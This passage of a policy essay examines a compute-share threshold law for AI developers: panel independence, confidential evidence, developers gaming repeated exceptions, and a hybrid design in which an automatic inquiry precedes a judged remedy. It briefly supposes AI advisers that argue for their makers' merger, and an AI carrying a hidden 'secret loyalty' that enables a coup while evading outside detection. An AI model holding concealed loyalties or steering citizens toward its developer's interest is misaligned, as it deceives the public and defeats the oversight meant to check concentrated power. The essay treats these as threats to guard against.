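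The people meant to judge the explanation may also become weaker as the indicator rises. Later in the same scenario, AI companies generate most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI systems. The council's economic models predict disaster if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about it are mostly using models made by the two merging companies, and those models argue that the merger is in the national interest.

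An early threshold is the best protection against this, because the panel would have to make its first decisions while courts, rival companies and voters are still strong. The law could also fix the panel's budget several years ahead and stop it from using a company's models to review that company. But 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its commitment to pause as its models approached the relevant thresholds. The law could require a two-year wait before any change to the threshold takes effect, but the legislature could usually abolish the wait too.

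### Secret evidence and familiar excuses

A developer can claim that the evidence is too sensitive to publish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the most informative signs of automated AI research, such as how many experiments a company runs and how much of its code AI writes, are proprietary. Computing power is easier to check from outside because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. The panel could also read confidential evidence and tell the public whether its decision depends on that evidence, much as METR did in its review of Anthropic.

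This works less well for how a company uses its computers. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that thresholds for computing power favour what officials can inspect in a data centre over people's intentions and how they use AI in practice. The thresholds also give the few companies that control the computers more influence over what evidence exists and which risks seem important. Military projects are harder still, because if a government classified a developer's largest data centre, the office might have to leave it out of the published share, which would then be too low just when the developer was becoming more closely tied to the army.

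Repeated explanations can also make a warning seem routine. A reading of 42% may be alarming the first time but look normal after three accepted explanations, as happened with Peru's emergency notices. The limit on reusing a reason helps, and the rules could also require each new case to start with the developer's earlier forecasts and how they turned out. If the panel concludes that the indicator itself is flawed, it should propose a public correction instead of granting another exception.

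A developer could get around the limit by giving a new reason every six months. It could dispute the measurement, then blame a temporary contract, then point to foreign competition, and finally promise to rent out its spare capacity. After two years, it could start again with the first reason. The law could prevent this by capping all exceptions at a total of one year in any three, but once that year was used up, the duty would become an automatic trigger and freeze the developer even if its latest explanation was true. Legislators could also respond to several harmless years above 40% by raising the threshold to 50%.

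### An automatic inquiry and a judged remedy

These problems are easier to manage if the law separates finding out what is happening from deciding what to do about it. In a hybrid design, reaching 30% would automatically trigger disclosure and an inquiry, and only the remedy would be left to judgment. This fits what the experts told Schuett and colleagues.

A lower threshold makes sense for the inquiry because a false alarm would do much less harm. It would take up staff time and some of the developer's attention, but nobody would have to stop expanding. In the slow-rise scenario, the inquiry would begin after six months, when the quarterly estimate reached 31%. The 41% reading would come 18 months later, and by then the panel would have evidence to judge the board's excuse. On current estimates, OpenAI is only about two points below 30%, so the first inquiry might come while the company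 is still easy to challenge.

Investigators could also examine what the indicator misses, including whether customers can switch to another supplier, who can change the instructions given to the most powerful models, and whether the army depends on the developer. The answers would help the panel choose a remedy. A developer whose rivals' data centres are late may need none. One that has bought up scarce chips to keep them from competitors could have to rent out some of its capacity, and one whose executives control military systems could lose the contracts for those systems.

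The law would have to make both the inquiry and the remedy hard to avoid. The published estimate should open the inquiry automatically, because American officials have kept aid flowing after coups by not formally finding that a coup had occurred. The law should also presume that a remedy will follow, because the European Commission has carried out many in-depth reviews of economic imbalances without ever asking for the corrective procedure. Under the hybrid, the inquiry would end after six months, because an open-ended inquiry could always be used as an excuse for not acting. The freeze would still apply at 40% unless the panel published reasons for a different remedy or none.

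The hybrid would still raise no alarm during a weekend coup, but in an earlier inquiry, investigators with enough skill and the right tools might have found the secret loyalty that made the coup possible. 80,000 Hours points out that outsiders may find such loyalties very hard to detect if one company's AI is much more sophisticated than everyone else's. If an inquiry missed one, that could even help the company, because it would have a clean report to show the panel when its share reached 40%.
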